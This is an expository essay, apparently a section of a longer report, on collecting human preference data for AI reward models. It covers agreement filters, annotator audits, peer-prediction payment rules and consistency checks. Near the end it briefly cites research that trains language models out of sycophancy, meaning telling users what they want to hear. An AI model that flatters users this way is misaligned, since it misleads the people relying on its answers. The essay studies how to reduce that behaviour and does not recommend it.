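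Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement between annotators as noise to resolve on items with a correct answer, and as information worth keeping on items that depend on people's own beliefs. They also reject keeping every answer, because some answers are careless even on opinion tasks.

Kraus and Kroll illustrate the danger with a UCLA study of television violence. Its researchers concentrated so much on agreement that they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their annotators agreed closely, but few viewers would have accepted the result. Detailed rules about tone or political bias could fail in the same way. A developer may still want such rules as a policy for its own product, but shouldn't then describe the labels as what people prefer.

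### Community Alignment and PRISM

A developer can check annotators closely without asking them to agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset Meta collected in 2025 that contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A vendor paid the annotators $28 to $90 an hour. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions and ignore "what you think the company or others might value".

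Every annotator began with ten training tasks, 9.4% of which were attention tests. In one, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one of the four responses was an essay. The others covered a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two or more tests had to leave. Groups of 500 could not start the main work until they had passed 85% of their tests. The average annotator saw only about one test during training, so the two-failure rule would have removed few people on its own.

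Written explanations probably did more for quality control. During their training, annotators explained every choice, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI tools. It removed more than 350 annotators in all, roughly one in ten. Meta did not list disagreement with other annotators or with its own preferences among its published reasons for removal.

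The audits may have affected some groups more than others. Annotators had to write their explanations in English, even when judging replies in Hindi or Portuguese. An auditor could have mistaken weak English for weak reasoning, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't speak English may be missing from the data. An auditor who dislikes an opinion may also find the argument for it less convincing, but a second auditor can at least check a written reason.

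Community Alignment also keeps individual answers, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Its main predecessor, PRISM, kept the individual answers of 1,500 annotators and focused on conversations about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that each PRISM prompt had only one annotator. With one answer per prompt, no majority can outvote anyone, but researchers can't tell whether an unusual choice reflects a minority opinion or a mistake. HH-RLHF also had one annotator per prompt, and its release doesn't show which answers came from the same person.

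The comparison with PRISM also showed that minority preferences can be lost before anyone annotates. The researchers asked 21 language models everyday questions and checked whether sets of four responses included any that expressed traditional values, such as religious faith or respect for authority. On average, only 15% of the sets did. When they prompted the models to write four responses with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. In their survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, many preferred the kind of response the models rarely wrote. If all four responses to a question about grief are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one can't choose it, even if they answer honestly and the filter is lenient.

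### What remains an inference

The published rules show that developers remove annotators and answers for disagreeing with others, but not that annotators changed their answers to agree. The HelpSteer2 paper says that annotations from people with consistently low agreement were removed. It doesn't say whether those people knew about the rule or lost pay.

The most suggestive evidence comes from HelpSteer3. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and programming tasks, tended to say that one response was "better" or "much better". Annotators from Translated, who judged the multilingual tasks, more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were older and possibly easier, so the responses differed less. Even if the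 first explanation is right, the training may have changed how strongly annotators stated their preferences without changing which response they preferred.

Meta told annotators to ignore the company's values, which shows that its researchers expected some annotators to guess at them. The instruction is not evidence of how many would have done so.

Outsiders know even less about the datasets behind commercial models. In June 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues complained that the developers of most leading models had released little information about their preference data. Meta had said that Llama 2 used over a million comparisons, but for Llama 3 it gave only a combined total of 10 million samples, which included other training examples as well as preference data.

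A developer with complete records could look for conforming reports by tracking the same annotators over several months and counting how often they dissented on contested pairs and how often they missed clear factual errors. If they dissented less over time but missed just as many errors, they were probably learning what others would say. The developer would have to include the answers it had filtered out and track each annotator separately, because removing dissenters also lowers the average rate of dissent.

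## Payment rules designed to reward honest minority answers

A developer with good records can look for conforming reports after the work is done, but economists and computer scientists have tried to prevent them by changing the payment so that an honest minority judgment earns more than conforming. Plain output agreement pays annotators for matching a peer, which favours the most common answer. The revised rules also compare annotators with one another, but adjust for how common each answer was expected to be.

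### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec asks each person two questions about an item: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? He then rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Suppose that a share *x*ₖ of people give answer *k*, that the group's average prediction for this share was *y*ₖ, and that the annotator's own prediction was *p*ₖ. (The average is a geometric mean.) An annotator who answers *k* scores

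log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

The first part scores the answer, and the second scores the prediction. The prediction score is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The requester chooses α, the weight on predictions.

If 30% of annotators answer B and the group predicted 20%, each of them earns log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. The other 70% answered A, which the group predicted at 80%, so they each earn log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. With α set to 1, anyone who personally predicted the 80/20 split also loses about 0.03.

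The rule works because people treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's. An annotator who prefers B usually expects more B answers than one who prefers A does. The annotator who prefers B therefore thinks the group's average prediction for B is too low, and expects to earn more by answering B. According to Prelec, this holds even for respondents who believe they are in the minority.

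The proof depends on the strong assumptions that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that everyone knows this. *Collective Revelation* illustrates the usual model with wine. Each person's preference for red or white works like a private coin toss, and everyone knows how the coin is weighted.

The group must also be large. Witkowski and Parkes found a case in which answering honestly no longer pays best when only three people answer, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). Developers of preference datasets often buy only three to five answers per item. Scores can also fall without limit when someone predicts 0% or 100%. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a later version that works with small groups and never charges anyone, but it pays everyone the maximum when they all give the same answer.

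### Paying more for matches on rare answers

The peer truth serum drops the prediction question. An annotator must still match a peer, but a match on a rare answer pays more. In the version by Radanovic and colleagues, the requester first calculates *R*(*k*), the share of all answers to similar items that were *k*. An annotator who answers *k* then receives

α(1/*R*(*k*) − 1) for a match, and −α otherwise.

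Here α only sets the size of the payments. In the earlier job with 2% spam, an annotator who judged a post to be spam had a 0.30 chance of matching a peer. About 6.8% of all honest answers in that job would be "spam". With α at one cent, the expected payments are

0.30/0.068 − 1 ≈ 3.4 cents for "spam", and 0.70/0.932 − 1 ≈ −0.25 cents for "not spam".

Answering honestly pays better even though the annotator expects a peer to disagree. Radanovic and colleagues require only that an annotator's own answer raise the chance of a peer giving the same answer by a larger factor than the chance of any other answer. In this example, the condition holds because an answer of "spam" raises the chance that a peer also answers "spam" from 7% to 30% and lowers the chance of "not spam".

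An earlier version required the requester to know *R* in advance, and workers could profit if they all reported the rarest answer. Calculating *R* from the workers' own answers removes that profit. If everyone says "not spam", then *R* is 1 and no one earns anything.

Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same rule in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* and illustrated its condition with the capital of Illinois, which many people wrongly think is Chicago. The rule can still reward the minority who know the capital and answer Springfield, provided that more people give that answer than would if Chicago really were the capital.

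### Subtracting the matches that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh start from a match on the same item and subtract the matching that two annotators would achieve without looking. In the simplest version, the score for an item is

The payment rule gives an annotator one point for matching a peer on an item and subtracts one point if the annotator's answer to a second item matches the peer's answer to a third.

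Two annotators who always answer "not spam" match on both shared and unrelated items, so they score zero. Two who toss coins also score zero on average. If half of the posts are spam and everyone is right 95% of the time, honest annotators match on 90.5% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so their average score is the difference, 0.405.

That margin shrinks when one answer dominates. When 2% of posts are spam, honest annotators match on 87.3% of unrelated items and have an average score of only 0.032. If an annotator values the time spent reading a post at one cent, the requester must pay more than 31 cents per point to make reading worthwhile, compared with 2.5 cents in the balanced job. Average pay would be about the same, but each mismatch would cost the annotator much more. Scores can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a fixed amount to every payment.

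Radanovic and colleagues show that this rule is a special case of theirs, in which the requester estimates *R* from only two tasks.

### An annotator who suspects that most people disagree

Suppose annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies, where A is the longer reply and B the shorter. On 80% of pairs, 70% of annotators prefer A, and on the other 20%, 70% prefer B. Annotators know these figures but can't tell which kind of pair they have. As in the earlier example, an annotator who prefers B should estimate a 0.55 chance that a peer prefers A. The table shows what this annotator can expect to earn from each report if everyone else is honest and the pool is large. For the truth serum, it includes only the score for the answer, because the prediction earns the same whichever answer the annotator reports. The rows use different scales, so only values within a row are comparable.

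| Rule | Reports B, the honest answer | Reports A |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.07 | −0.07 |

All three corrections reverse the incentive, but only because the annotator's own reaction is the best available clue to what others think. Suppose instead that the annotator recognises the pair as one on which 70% prefer A. B makes up 38% of all answers in the job, so under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule an honest B earns 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08, and a false A earns +0.08. Experienced annotators are most likely to be in this position because they have learned what the crowd likes.

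Visible features of the items cause a related problem. Radanovic and colleagues warn that workers could profitably coordinate on any feature that distinguishes tasks, and recommend batches of very similar-looking tasks, but pairs of chatbot replies rarely look that similar. Suppose the requester records each choice as "first" or "second", and everyone picks the longer reply without reading. Annotators then always match on the same pair and match half the time on unrelated pairs, so they average 0.5 under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. Honest annotators, who match on 58% of shared pairs, average 0.08. If the requester instead records the choices as "longer" and "shorter", picking by length earns zero, but requesters can do this only for features they have thought of.

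### Two groups with lasting differences of taste

The corrections fail more seriously when the same people disagree throughout a job. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the more detailed of two replies and 30% always prefer the more concise one. The order is random, so "first" and "second" are equally common answers overall. An honest annotator from the smaller group matches a random peer on 30% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule this annotator earns

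0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per pair for honesty, and 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for reporting the larger group's choice.

The peer truth serum gives 0.3/0.5 − 1 = −0.4 and 0.7/0.5 − 1 = +0.4.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every task has a true answer, which a careful worker finds at least half the time. With two opposed groups, no choice of true answer satisfies this assumption for everyone. If the larger group's preference counts as true, the smaller group is wrong on every pair, and the rule pays its members as it would pay workers who find the right answer and then report the opposite. Replacing an accuracy of *p* with 1 − *p* flips the sign of the payment. The peer truth serum fails for a similar reason, since a smaller-group member's preference for "first" makes a peer less likely, rather than more likely, to answer "first". Radanovic and colleagues say their method can cover subjective preferences, but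 they mean preferences that are noisy readings of a common underlying state.

Kamble and colleagues show that changing the payment formula cannot fix this. In their example, Bob loves action movies and Alice loves dramas. When Bob judges a movie good, he infers that it is probably an action movie, which helps him predict other people's ratings. When Alice judges the same movie bad, she also infers that it is probably an action movie, so she expects the same ratings from others. If payment depends on other people's reports, Bob and Alice therefore have the same expected payment for any given answer. A rule that makes "good" strictly more profitable than "bad" for Bob also makes it more profitable for Alice, even though she would be lying if she said it. Asking them to predict other people's ratings as well does not help, because they would make the same predictions.

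Most jobs mix such pairs with clearer ones. Suppose 60% of items divide the two groups this way, and everyone is right 95% of the time on the rest. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, an honest annotator from the smaller group earns an average of 0.04 per item, about a seventh of the 0.28 earned by an equally careful annotator from the larger group. The annotator from the smaller group would also earn 0.28 by reporting the larger group's view on the divided items.

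With the truth serum, by contrast, if everyone knows that 30% prefer concise replies, everyone predicts 30%, and both answers score log(1) = 0. The pressure to conform disappears, though nothing rewards honesty either. If the others predict only 20%, an honest minority answer scores the 0.41 calculated above. But if they predict 40%, it scores log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29, while the majority's answer scores +0.15. Annotators therefore still have a reason to hide their view if they know that others overestimate the size of their group, as could happen when a small group has loud advocates.

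A requester who knew the groups could compare each annotator only with peers who share the same taste. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, honest annotators in both groups would then earn 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The requester could instead record the choices as "detailed" and "concise", which makes the expected payment zero whatever anyone reports. This removes the incentive to conform, but also any incentive to read carefully. Both remedies require the requester to know in advance what divides people, which is often what the data was collected to find out.

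### What happened when researchers tried the truth serum

The most encouraging trials used questions on which researchers could detect dishonesty. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes several studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used much larger samples and questions whose overall distribution of honest answers was known. The truth serum moved answers closer to that distribution. It also changed the answers to a marketing question with no known honest distribution, but nobody could tell whether they had become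 more honest.

Results on opinions are weaker. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that the rule changes how people rate their own attitudes on agree-disagree scales. It found no significant difference from a group without the incentive, and took this as evidence that any effect is small. It also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes people's own answers. This would be a drawback in annotation, because annotators would have to think about the majority on every item.

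Neville and Williams, in *Does Truth Pay?*, randomly assigned 877 people to ordinary pay, the truth serum, or the truth serum with an interim payment. They expected the serum to increase agreement with socially undesirable statements, but participants in the truth serum groups agreed with them less. The interim payment made no significant difference. Participants' private beliefs are unknown, but the shift was away from the unpopular answers that the rule is meant to protect.

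### Students who graded one another's work

Radanovic and colleagues tested the peer truth serum on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL. The students graded one another's quizzes, which asked them to add missing code and find errors. For grading, they earned bonus points toward their own marks. One group received a fixed number of points, another earned them for matching a peer, and the third earned them under the peer truth serum. The groups swapped schemes from quiz to quiz. The researchers counted a grade as an error if it differed from the teaching assistants' correction.

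| Scheme, third quiz | Students | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flat points | 14 | 11.98% |
| Points for matching a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |

The peer truth serum did better than plain matching (p = 0.026) and flat points (p = 0.0497) on the third quiz, when each student graded ten partial solutions. On the first two quizzes, when each student graded four, the schemes did not differ significantly. One significant result in three quizzes, with about 15 students per group, is modest evidence, especially since 0.0497 is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold. The students also had the correct solutions, so the experiment can show that the rule encourages careful work, but it doesn't test honest minority judgments.

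The Halloween candy game tested honesty more directly. In that game, a corrected payment rule stopped most unanimous answers but did not make most players truthful.

### Whether people understand the rules

A payment rule can change behaviour only if annotators understand what it rewards or trust someone who tells them. Kamble and colleagues argue that complicated descriptions have kept most such rules out of practical use, and they tested how well workers understood theirs. They recruited 223 Mechanical Turk workers to advise Sam, a fictional student grading an essay. In one version, Sam thinks the essay deserves an A. He believes that only 20% of essays get an A and that Lisa, the other grader, has a 40% chance of agreeing with him. The rule pays $5 if both report A and $1.25 if both report B. Sam can therefore expect 0.4 × $5 = $2.00 if he honestly reports A and 0.6 × $1.25 = $0.75 if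 he lies and reports B.

Other workers saw an inverted version, in which the payments became penalties and lying paid better. The researchers also described a rival rule by Radanovic and Faltings, whose payments took several steps of addition to calculate. The researchers told workers how the payments worked but not whether honesty paid more, and gave a 30-cent bonus for correct advice with a reasonable explanation.

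| Rule described | Advised honesty when honesty paid | Advised honesty when lying paid |
|---|---|---|
| Kamble and colleagues | 80.3% of 61 | 47.2% of 53 |
| Rival rule | 50.0% of 60 | 40.8% of 49 |

Workers gave the right advice more often under the simpler rule than under its rival. Kamble and colleagues report p = 0.02, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.04. The effect of reversing the incentive is more informative. The share of workers who advised honesty changed by 33 percentage points under the simpler rule and by 9 under the rival. Many workers therefore hardly responded to the description of the rival rule.

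Even under the simpler rule, nearly half of the workers advised honesty when lying paid more. Some were probably guessing, and others may have thought that honesty was the right advice whatever the payments. This partly helps requesters, because people who are honest by default don't need to follow the payment arithmetic. But it also means that honest answers from most people in a trial are weak evidence that the payment rule worked. Actual annotators would have a harder job, because these workers were given Sam's beliefs as exact percentages and could assume that all the other graders were honest.

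The other option is to tell annotators that honesty pays best without explaining the mathematics. Annotators can't easily check that claim, because their payment depends on answers that only the requester sees. The claim could also be false under the peer truth serum or the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule for someone who is persistently in the minority.

### Proposals for human feedback on language models

Several recent papers apply these ideas to the data behind reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the way developers collect feedback "determines which preferences are observed and how costly truthful feedback is". In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment rule specifically for comparisons. Each person judges a single pair and receives a bonus or penalty based on other people's comparisons. The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity,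 which means that if most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, the majority for X over Z is at least as large as either of those majorities. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more.

The transitivity assumption can hold even when people fall into lasting groups with opposed tastes. If 70% of people rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other 30% rank them in reverse, every pairwise majority is 70%, so the assumption holds. Members of the smaller group who knew this would expect other people's comparisons to contradict theirs, so the problem of opposed tastes probably remains. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on two existing datasets.

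Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, also have human preferences about AI in mind. They found that, without strong assumptions, no existing rule makes honesty the best way both to earn the highest average score and to clear a cut-off. They proposed a rule called enforced agreement that does both when there are two possible answers.

All these rules assume that annotators care about their pay and not about what the developer does with their answers. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, imagines three judges who do care about the outcome of a debate between Harvard and a prison team. They are biased against Harvard, so each favours the better team only 40% of the time when it is Harvard, but 90% of the time when it is the prison team. A majority vote picks the better team in 66% of cases. Declaring Harvard the winner when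 its support exceeds the judges' average prediction of that support raises this to 75%. But a judge who wants Harvard to win can predict that nobody else will support it, which lowers the average. If every judge makes the prediction that most helps their preferred side, the result is the same as a majority vote.

Some annotators may also want to influence how a chatbot behaves. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging annotators for the harm their reports cause others. Suppose two annotators would gain 3 and 2 points if the model favoured A, and a third would gain 4 if it favoured B. Honest reports select A, by 5 points to 4. If the third annotator claims a gain of 6, the model favours B, but this annotator must pay the 5 points the others lost and ends up 1 point worse off. The charge discourages exaggeration by people who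 care about the outcome. It gives indifferent annotators no reason to read the replies, and crowdworkers paid a few cents per task are unlikely to accept a job in which they might owe money.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls payments "often impractical in real-world applications" and instead changes the training method so that misreporting is less useful. According to the 2026 survey, this somewhat lowers the quality of the resulting model.

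Two further papers apply truthful elicitation with language models, rather than people, as the respondents. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) evaluates and trains models by scoring each participant's answer on how much it improves an expert's predictions of the other participants' answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses Prelec's score to train a model to stop telling users what they want to hear.

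No published trial appears to have used any of the corrected rules to pay people for choosing between AI responses. The closest is Liu and colleagues' test of a gold-question contract on Prolific. The experiment described earlier, which compares flat pay with a bonus for matching, could test one of these rules by adding a group paid under it. Annotators in that group should choose B on contested pairs about as often as those on flat pay, and catch more of the planted errors.

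## Telling careless answers from honest disagreement

Payment rules do little to protect annotators whose tastes differ from the majority's throughout a job. A requester can instead check for carelessness directly, without comparing anyone's opinion with the majority's.

Suppose five annotators compare two chatbot replies, and four choose A while one chooses B. Suppose also that careful annotators split 70/30 in favour of A, and that a fifth of the pool clicks at random. The probability that an annotator is careful and prefers B is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that an annotator clicks B at random is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The lone B therefore has a 71% chance of being an honest minority judgment (0.24/0.34). If careful annotators chose A 95% of the time, that chance would fall to 29%, and the vote would probably be a random click. The requester can't tell which it is from the vote alone,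 but can find out more about the person who cast it.

### Showing the same item twice

The simplest check is to show annotators a few items twice, some time apart, and count how often their answers match. Suppose a careful annotator has settled preferences but slips 5% of the time. The two answers match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, whichever reply the annotator prefers. Someone who clicks at random matches half the time. If the requester repeats five pairs and requires at least four matches, the careful annotator passes 93% of the time and the random clicker 19%. Swapping the order of the replies the second time also catches people who always click the first button, because they contradict themselves on every pair.

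People who always choose the longer reply without reading it easily pass a check that repeats pairs. Careful people can fail it if they are torn, since an annotator who would choose A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time. The requester should therefore repeat pairs on which the annotator claimed a strong preference, and wait long enough for the annotator to forget the first answer.

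Researchers also use self-consistency to estimate how much disagreement is noise. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that when a toxicity dataset classifies a comment as toxic, more than a third of annotators disagree on average, even after a correction for noisy labels.

### Predicting annotators from their own answers

Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, look for consistency across different items, which saves paying for repeats. Their method has four steps:

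1. Show a language model ten comments with the labels that one annotator gave them.
2. Ask the model to predict the same annotator's labels on the other comments.
3. Compare the predictions with the real labels.
4. Remove the annotator if the match falls below a cut-off.

The F1 score, 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), measures how well an annotator's labels match the model's. *TP* is the number of comments that both the model and the annotator call offensive, *FP* the number that only the model does, and *FN* the number that only the annotator does. One annotator with a low score had labelled a remark about former students' passion for the arts as offensive and a comment containing a racial slur as inoffensive.

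Dutta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of social media comments. With a cut-off of 0.45, it kept about 70% of the annotators in the larger dataset and 55% in the smaller. They then had the same language model predict how each US political group (Democrats, Republicans and Independents) would label comments. On the larger dataset, its F1 scores were 0.67 to 0.70 with this method and 0.64 to 0.67 when they instead removed annotators using CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by their agreement with others. The gap was wider on the smaller dataset, where the scores were 0.56 to 0.62 with the method and 0.44 to 0.45 with CrowdTruth.

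Some of that advantage comes from the design of the test. The model first selects the people whose answers it can predict easily, so it should then do better at predicting their groups. Dutta and colleagues did not test ARTICLE on known spammers, and it isn't clear how many of the annotators it removed were careless. Spammers made up at most 19% of annotators in the datasets that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested, whereas ARTICLE removed 30% and 45%.

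The cut-off is also low enough to let many random clickers through. If an annotator and the model each independently call half of the comments offensive, F1 averages about 0.5. In the larger dataset, the same five people labelled each set of 20 comments, so an annotator who did one set had only ten labels left for the test. With ten labels, a random clicker has about a 55% chance of scoring at least 0.45. An annotator who marks everything offensive does even better, because the model can learn that pattern from the examples.

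Honest annotators can also fail consistency checks. Dutta and colleagues present one annotator as inconsistent for calling one comment offensive and another inoffensive, although both comments opposed government control of abortion. But the first commenter also disapproved of abortion and called the "rioting" ridiculous, while the second mocked the religious right. A reader who strongly supports abortion rights could sincerely find only the first offensive. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no robust way to separate such justified differences from real inconsistency.

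The language model's predictions may also reflect the majority's view. Suppose that, in the earlier job where 60% of items are contested, the model ignores the ten examples and always predicts the larger group's answer. If the two answers are equally common overall, a member of the smaller group gets an F1 score of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and is excluded despite being perfectly consistent, while a member of the larger group scores 0.98. The ten examples should prevent this when an annotator's taste is easy to infer, such as a preference for short replies, but they may not reveal subtler tastes.

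Changing the language model changes which annotators fail. Dutta and colleagues scored annotators with several models and, for each model, treated the lower-scoring half as inconsistent. Any two of these lists shared roughly 75% to 80% of their names, where two random halves would share 50%. An annotator about to lose access to work therefore has good reason to ask for a person's review, since there is roughly a one-in-four chance that another model would have passed them.

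### Asking for a reason

A careless annotator finds it harder to justify an answer than to click one. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, tested this with Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also had to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Both versions paid five cents and were open to workers with any approval rating. Five workers judged each of 700 pages, and the researchers measured accuracy against existing expert judgments.

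| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Kutlu and colleagues got these gains without looking at the excerpts. They had expected that finding plausible support for a random answer would take at least as much effort as doing the task, and that workers would see a higher risk of getting caught. The excerpts may also have changed who did the work, since the researchers note that some workers may have avoided or abandoned a task that looked longer for the same money.

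Keeping only the ratings whose excerpts resembled another worker's raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%, but it makes agreement the test again. Someone who rejects a chatbot reply because of a sentence that nobody else noticed would have that rating discarded. In another version, four reviewers saw the first worker's rating and excerpt before giving their own, and the majority was again 96% accurate. On questions of taste, though, reviewers who see somebody else's answer first may simply go along with it.

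On contested items, the requester should check whether an annotator's reason fits the text, not whether it is persuasive. A reader who prefers A can still confirm that "B answers the question in the first line." Meta's auditors rated written explanations in a similar way for the Community Alignment dataset. Quoted excerpts work better for reasons about errors or particular phrases than for reasons about length or tone, which no single passage can show. Even in the web-page task, workers couldn't point to supporting text about 10% of the time. Written explanations can cover more kinds of reasons, but annotators can now have a chatbot write them.

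Asking workers to justify their answers also costs more. Kutlu and colleagues cite an experiment by Drapeau and others in which workers justified their answers in their own words and reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy improved, but spending the same budget on more answers improved it further. That comparison assumes each question has a correct answer. When careful people split 70/30, collecting more votes measures the split more precisely but doesn't show which of the minority votes were careless.

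### Comparing annotators with people who think alike

Annotators with unusual tastes should still agree with others who share them. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes a way to find groups of like-minded annotators without knowing anything else about them. The researchers compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, and treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. They then group the annotators with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin texts labelled for sentiment, eleven annotators formed clusters of three, three and five. Each cluster labels an item by majority vote, and a model learns to predict each cluster's labels separately.

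A requester could use this to check individuals by comparing each annotator only with the rest of their cluster. In the job with 60% contested items, two members of the smaller group match on 96% of items, but one member from each group match on only 36%. A random clicker matches anyone about half the time. Comparing everyone with the whole pool would therefore make the smaller group look worse than the random clicker. Comparing within clusters would correctly rank the smaller group higher.

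The researchers did not test whether clustering finds careless people. K-means puts everyone in a cluster, even those who resemble nobody, so the requester still has to look for people who fit their cluster poorly. Careless people who use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer reply or asking the same chatbot, would agree closely with each other and form their own cluster. The requester could expose them with gold questions that have undisputed answers and on which the shortcut gives the wrong one.

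The researchers did test prediction. On all 15 datasets where they applied clustering, one version of their model (a shared network with a separate output for each cluster) beat a model trained on majority votes. They scored both by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. Some of the largest gains are due in large part to weak baselines. On the Nigerian Pidgin data, the majority-vote model scored 23.5, while always answering "negative" would score about 23.7. On the Mozambican Portuguese data, it scored 26.5, about the same as always answering "neutral" would. The researchers also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored them against the original majority labels, so a minority cluster could still be outvoted two to one.

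Sorting people by a known trait doesn't reliably produce like-minded groups. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) measured how much US political groups agreed about which YouTube comments were offensive. Krippendorff's alpha among Republicans was 0.139, and a matching measure of their agreement with everyone else was slightly higher, at 0.154. For Democrats the figures were 0.176 and 0.148. If a requester checked Republicans only against other Republicans, most would appear to disagree with their group.

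Pandita and colleagues, who describe CrowdTruth as an algorithm designed to dissolve disagreement, also used it to remove annotators with very low scores from a sample of a toxicity dataset. Of the 17 they removed, 12 leaned Republican, although Republicans made up only 28% of annotators in the larger sample that Dutta and colleagues drew from the same data. The filter seems to have removed mostly members of a political minority, but they had also disagreed with fellow Republicans, since alpha among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.185 to 0.307. Some may have been careless, and others may have held views that were rare even within their party.

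Clustering also needs annotators who have judged many of the same items. If the assignments in HelpSteer3 were random, only 1–2% of annotator pairs would have judged even one comparison in common, and calculating a kappa for a pair requires far more than one.

### Asking for a guess as well as an opinion

If a task asks only for a personal view, annotators who suspect that the requester wants the crowd's answer may give their guess at that answer instead. A second question lets them record the guess separately. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether they found a comment offensive and whether people with different political leanings would, calling the second kind of answer vicarious. They aimed for 20 annotators per comment and set quotas of at least six Democrats, six Republicans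 and six Independents because 66% of the workers in their pilot were Democrats.

For pairs of chatbot replies, the questions would be "Which do you prefer?" and "Which would most people prefer?" An annotator who answers B and then A thinks their own preference is unusual. Random clicking is unlikely to produce this pattern repeatedly on pairs where A is the popular choice. But two answers of A could come from someone who prefers A, a careless annotator, or someone hiding a preference for B. The second question therefore provides some evidence that a dissenter is honest, but it doesn't identify annotators who conform.

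Weerasooriya and colleagues asked all their annotators for their own view and for a prediction of others' answers, so their data can't show whether the second question makes answers to the first more honest. Unlike Prelec's truth serum, the questions carry no payment for accuracy, and they don't remove any pressure an agreement filter puts on the first answer. Asking for the personal view first is still sensible, because thinking about others' answers may change one's own.

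People's guesses about how a group would answer also cannot replace that group's own answers. Democrats' guesses about Republicans agreed with Republicans' actual answers at 0.127, on a scale where 0 is chance. Republicans' guesses about Democrats scored 0.140. Independents did better, at 0.163 for Republicans and 0.183 for Democrats. Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting others, whereas Pandita and colleagues, using different measures on the same dataset, found that Democrats were. Members of each party hardly agreed among themselves, so there was little shared party opinion to predict.

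Pandita and colleagues suggest that a requester with a small budget might hire slightly more Independents. But they warn against this where coded insults are likely, because most people outside the targeted group may not notice them.

### Keeping each annotator's labels

When a dataset records who gave each answer, developers can train a model on each annotator's labels and postpone or skip the vote that would combine them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with a shared network that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator. They trained it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had marked as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. Each label adjusts both the shared network and the output of the annotator who gave it.

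The model scored an F1 of 59.5 at predicting the majority's label, compared with 57.3 for a standard model trained on majority votes. It scored 63.2 at predicting individual annotators' labels. Training took 22.3 minutes, against 20.5 for the standard model and 158.4 for 18 separate models. The spread of its predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than two common measures of uncertainty, so a moderation team could use that spread to choose divisive posts for human review.

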